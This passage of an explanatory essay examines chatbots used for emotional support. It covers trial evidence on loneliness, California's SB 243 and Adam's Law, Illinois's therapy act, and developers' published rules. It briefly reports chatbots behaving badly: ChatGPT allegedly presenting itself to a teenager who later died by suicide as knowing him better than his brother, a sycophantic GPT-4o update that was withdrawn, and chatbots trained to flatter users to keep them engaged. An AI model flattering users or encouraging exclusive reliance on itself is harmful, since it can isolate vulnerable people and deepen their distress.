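Shi and colleagues worry that chatbots will weaken human relationships. People build relationships partly by telling each other their troubles, so someone who takes those troubles to ChatGPT may, in a few years, have fewer close friends and less practice at making them. Kirk and colleagues see a milder problem in their results, that people may spend time on something that does them little good.

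So far, the evidence for missed benefits is stronger than the evidence for damaged relationships. In OpenAI's trial, personal conversations changed people's stated preferences but had no significant effect on how much they socialised. In Kirk's study, users' social health was about the same with the friendliest versions as with the most distant ones. Even with companion apps, where a loss of human contact might seem most likely, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant change in social health or relationships among 183 people over 21 days, though users who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more.

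These trials could easily have missed a slow effect, however. OpenAI's trial required only five minutes a day, or 2 hours and 20 minutes over the month, which is too little to crowd out many friendships. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study did find slightly lower satisfaction with social life among users of an agreeable chatbot. All the models in these month-long trials are also several generations old now.

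How much someone misses by using a chatbot depends on what they would have done otherwise. The student trial allows a rough estimate. If a share q of a person's chatbot conversations replaces conversations with people, and the benefits simply add up, then

missed reduction in loneliness ≈ q × 9%

A student who would otherwise have texted a classmate every time (q = 1) misses the whole 9%, and one who would have done so half the time misses about 4.5%. A student who would otherwise have written in a diary or done nothing (q = 0) misses none of it.

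This also helps explain how some people can benefit even when averages barely change. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked chatbots to less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. The person in Ajmani's survey who used a chatbot overnight had nobody to call at that hour and needed to get through the night until they could phone their therapist. A trial that asks thousands of mostly healthy adults to chat every weekday will include few such nights, so they will have little effect on the average.

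Path dependence could connect these helpful nights with Shi and colleagues' worry. Someone may start using ChatGPT at three in the morning because everyone they know is asleep. After a few months, they may also use it at seven in the evening, when their brother would have answered the phone. By then q is no longer zero. Testing for this would mean following people for much longer than a month and recording whom they contacted after a bad day, as well as whom they said they would prefer to contact.

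## California's chatbot law and developers' rules for emotional conversations

People can start confiding in a chatbot they opened for a practical task, which makes it hard for lawmakers to decide which products to regulate. California made one attempt with Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. The law took effect in January 2026.

### Does SB 243 cover ChatGPT?

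California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; video game characters that can discuss only the game; and voice-activated speakers that neither form relationships nor tend to stir emotions.

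Suppose a woman in Fresno asks ChatGPT to help with an email to her landlord about ending her lease early. She explains that her partner moved out on Sunday. A few messages later, she writes that she hasn't told anyone and keeps waking at four in the morning.

ChatGPT easily meets the first parts of the definition, since it is an AI system that she writes to in plain English and that gives humanlike replies adapted to her messages. Whether it can meet her "social needs" is less clear because the law doesn't define them, but comfort after a breakup seems a fair example. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so it can arguably sustain a relationship. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it doesn't matter that she only wanted an email.

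The exclusions probably don't help OpenAI. Drafting an email sounds like productivity, but people also use ChatGPT for other things, and it is neither a game character nor a smart speaker. On this reading, ChatGPT was already a companion chatbot before she mentioned her partner. A letter-drafting bot supplied by her employer would be harder to classify, because the law doesn't make clear whether one conversation about a breakup would mean the bot was no longer used only for work.

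Lawyers disagree about which chatbots the definition covers. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that it could also cover virtual assistants and website chatbots, while another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, thinks bots built for practical purposes are exempt. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes companion chatbots more narrowly than the law does, as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated relationships, which would leave ChatGPT out.

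### What the law would do for her

Even if SB 243 covers ChatGPT, it does little for the woman in Fresno. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, but she already knows ChatGPT is an AI. The company must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under it, the chatbot must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but she has expressed neither.

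California's law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law defines neither those methods nor suicidal ideation. OpenAI would therefore have to decide whether a user who wrote "I can't see the point of any of this" was expressing suicidal ideation.

Anyone injured because a company breaks the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. These counts will be hard to interpret because they could rise if more users were in danger or if a company made its detector more sensitive, and because people often don't act on a referral.

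### Adam's Law and the change for children

SB 243 is still in force in December 2026, but its rules for children are due to be replaced. Under those rules, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell the child that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which repeals these rules and substitutes a much longer list. Eichen and Leong report that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most of its duties starting that July.

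The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It adds rules about emotional reliance that the 2025 law lacked. Companies that allow children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- giving disproportionate praise or flattery
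- discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

By default, the chatbot can't use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, with a conditional exception for those aged 16 or over. A child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A chatbot could therefore stop remembering earlier conversations with an adult because the company would rather not check ages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, as can their parents, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

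The repeal of the old rules has no delayed start, so the three-hour reminders appear to end in January, six months before the new protections begin. Companies could keep the reminders voluntarily until July.

### Illinois regulates the offer of therapy

Illinois took a different approach in 2025 with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which bans anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as a service "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with experience of similar problems, and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

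If the woman lived in Chicago, whether the Act applied would therefore depend on what OpenAI was offering her. A company that sells an "AI therapist" clearly risks violating it. ChatGPT is a general assistant that responded sympathetically while helping with an email, so the Act probably doesn't cover the conversation. But "improve" is a broad word. If she asked ChatGPT to act as her therapist and it ran weekly sessions, a regulator could argue that OpenAI was providing therapy, however it advertised ChatGPT.

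The Act is stricter with therapists who use AI. They can use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with safeguards, for keeping notes, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a professional setting. A therapist who gave clients a chatbot to console them between sessions would break the law, even though those clients could get the same consoling words from ChatGPT on their own.

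This difference is reasonable because people trust a chatbot more when a clinician recommends it or a company calls it therapy. But the Act places the most restrictions on purpose-built therapy bots, the kind that has shown some benefit in trials, and may push people towards general assistants not designed for treatment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Neither state's law covers how a chatbot should answer an ordinary message about a breakup. That is mostly up to the developers, who publish their own rules.

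OpenAI's rules for emotional conversations are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. It put this guidance among the rules that users and developers can't override.

A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attention to people's circumstances, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found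 the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the guidance on relationships has probably not changed much.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Emotional reliance produces many difficult cases. Suppose the woman comes back every night for three weeks and says she just wants to vent and doesn't want to hear about calling friends. Faithfulness to her intent is a reason to listen without mentioning friends. Human agency could be a reason either to respect her choice or to help her depend less on the chatbot.

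Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, deals with reliance more directly. The version published in January 2026 lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. On reflection a year from now, the woman may well be glad that she had somewhere to write at four in the morning, but sorry that she never told her sister.

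The constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This suits people who find such suggestions dismissive, but people who hide how bad things are can turn the suggestions off too.

Both companies broadly want a chatbot that comforts people without encouraging them to rely on it alone. But a model may not follow its developer's published rules. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI describes a test for emotional reliance in which another language model checks replies for violations of OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

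This kind of test can catch a chatbot that tells someone it is the only one who understands them, but it is less useful for finding out whether a reply helped. The reply "I'm sorry, but you should speak to a professional" would probably pass, even if the user then closed the chat and told nobody.

### Naming general assistants in the law

In June 2026, three months before Adam's Law, Shi and colleagues proposed going further than SB 243 for users of all ages. They cite their finding that a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preferences towards AI. Their first proposal is to make clear that the law covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

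Wider coverage would settle the lawyers' disagreement, and it makes sense because people get emotional support from whichever chatbot they already use. But it would change almost nothing for the woman in Fresno, who isn't suicidal and knows she is talking to an AI, unless the law also required something new in conversations like hers.

Shi and colleagues want the law's scope to depend on what systems "do in practice", whereas SB 243's scope depends on what they are capable of. That could make SB 243 broader, because nearly any fluent chatbot can console someone, possibly including a bank's help bot built on a modern language model. The bank could reasonably object to having the same duties as OpenAI. Lawmakers could exempt services that rarely have emotional conversations, but companies would then need to measure how often they occur.

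### Separating support from engagement

Shi and colleagues also want regulators to stop companies from tying emotional support to engagement measures such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. They worry that a company that profits from longer use will train its chatbot to flatter people and keep them talking. Their most serious example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family testified to the US Senate that the chatbot had presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did.

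OpenAI already accepts part of this proposal. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and a legal rule would let someone outside the company check that judgment.

A ban on training chatbots to maximize the time people spend with them could still miss flattery that comes from other signals. OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it later withdrew using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure approval of a reply, not time spent. Companies also need some engagement data for safety, because they can't notice that someone has started talking to a chatbot for six hours a night unless they record how long people use it. A workable rule would let companies collect this data but restrict using it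 to train models or set sales targets.

The proposal for independent audits depends on the same data. Shi and colleagues want auditors to check whether heavy use for support goes together with loneliness or less contact with people. Such a link wouldn't show which caused the other, as with heavy use in OpenAI's trial. The audits under Adam's Law have the more modest aim of checking whether companies follow the rules on children's safety.

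### Limiting what the chatbot remembers

Shi and colleagues would also limit what chatbots remember between emotionally supportive conversations, because they believe memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. Adam's Law now sets a similar limit for children by default. But the evidence that memory harms adults is weak. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no difference to users' health.

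Forgetting also has drawbacks. The woman would have to explain the breakup again every night. A chatbot that forgot her earlier messages couldn't notice that she was sleeping less each week, or that she had asked 15 times whether her partner might come back. It also couldn't remind her of the trusted sister she had once mentioned. Adam's Law partly avoids this problem by allowing a chatbot to keep information necessary for a child's safety.

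A cap on memory would also be difficult to apply to a conversation about both a lease and a breakup. If the chatbot forgets the whole conversation, the user loses the work on her email. If it forgets only the emotional part, software has to decide which sentences are emotional. The October 2026 Model Spec leans toward using memory, with new guidance on how memories should help models understand what people want. Giving the user a choice, such as "Remember the lease but not the rest", might work better than a fixed limit.

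### A notice when the conversation turns emotional

A notice to users is the proposal most likely to change the woman's conversation. Shi and colleagues would require companies to warn new users that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may reduce their preference for human connection. The chatbot would then notify people when a task had turned into support, so that they notice a change they might otherwise miss.

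Detecting that moment reliably would be hard because supportive conversations are rare. Suppose that 29 of every 1,000 conversations are supportive, roughly the share Anthropic found, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 28 supportive conversations and 49 others, so nearly two-thirds of the notices would be mistakes. A novelist writing a funeral scene would keep getting notices that the conversation had become emotional, and users might learn to ignore them.

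A correct notice could do more harm than a mistaken one. The woman has just told ChatGPT something she hasn't told anyone else. If a formal message about emotional support and human connection then appears, she may feel she has said too much. Many people turn to a chatbot because they fear that reaction from a person. Some people experience helpline referrals as a rejection, although researchers have not yet tested whether a brief notice has the same effect.

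The notice would also show her that software sorts her messages by how emotional they are, which might make her more guarded. That isn't a good reason to hide the sorting from her, since the company already stores what she writes. But a notice may not be worth much discomfort if it doesn't change what people do, and the warning banner Ibrahim and colleagues tested didn't reliably reduce a chatbot's influence.

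Shi and colleagues also suggest periodically prompting users to share a worry with a friend, relative or professional. A prompt on a timer could arrive in the middle of a panic attack or send someone back to a relative who had hurt them. Developers could instead train the chatbot to suggest talking to someone when it fits the conversation, as in the bridge conversations that Ajmani and colleagues propose. For example, the chatbot might help the woman in Fresno write a text to her sister.
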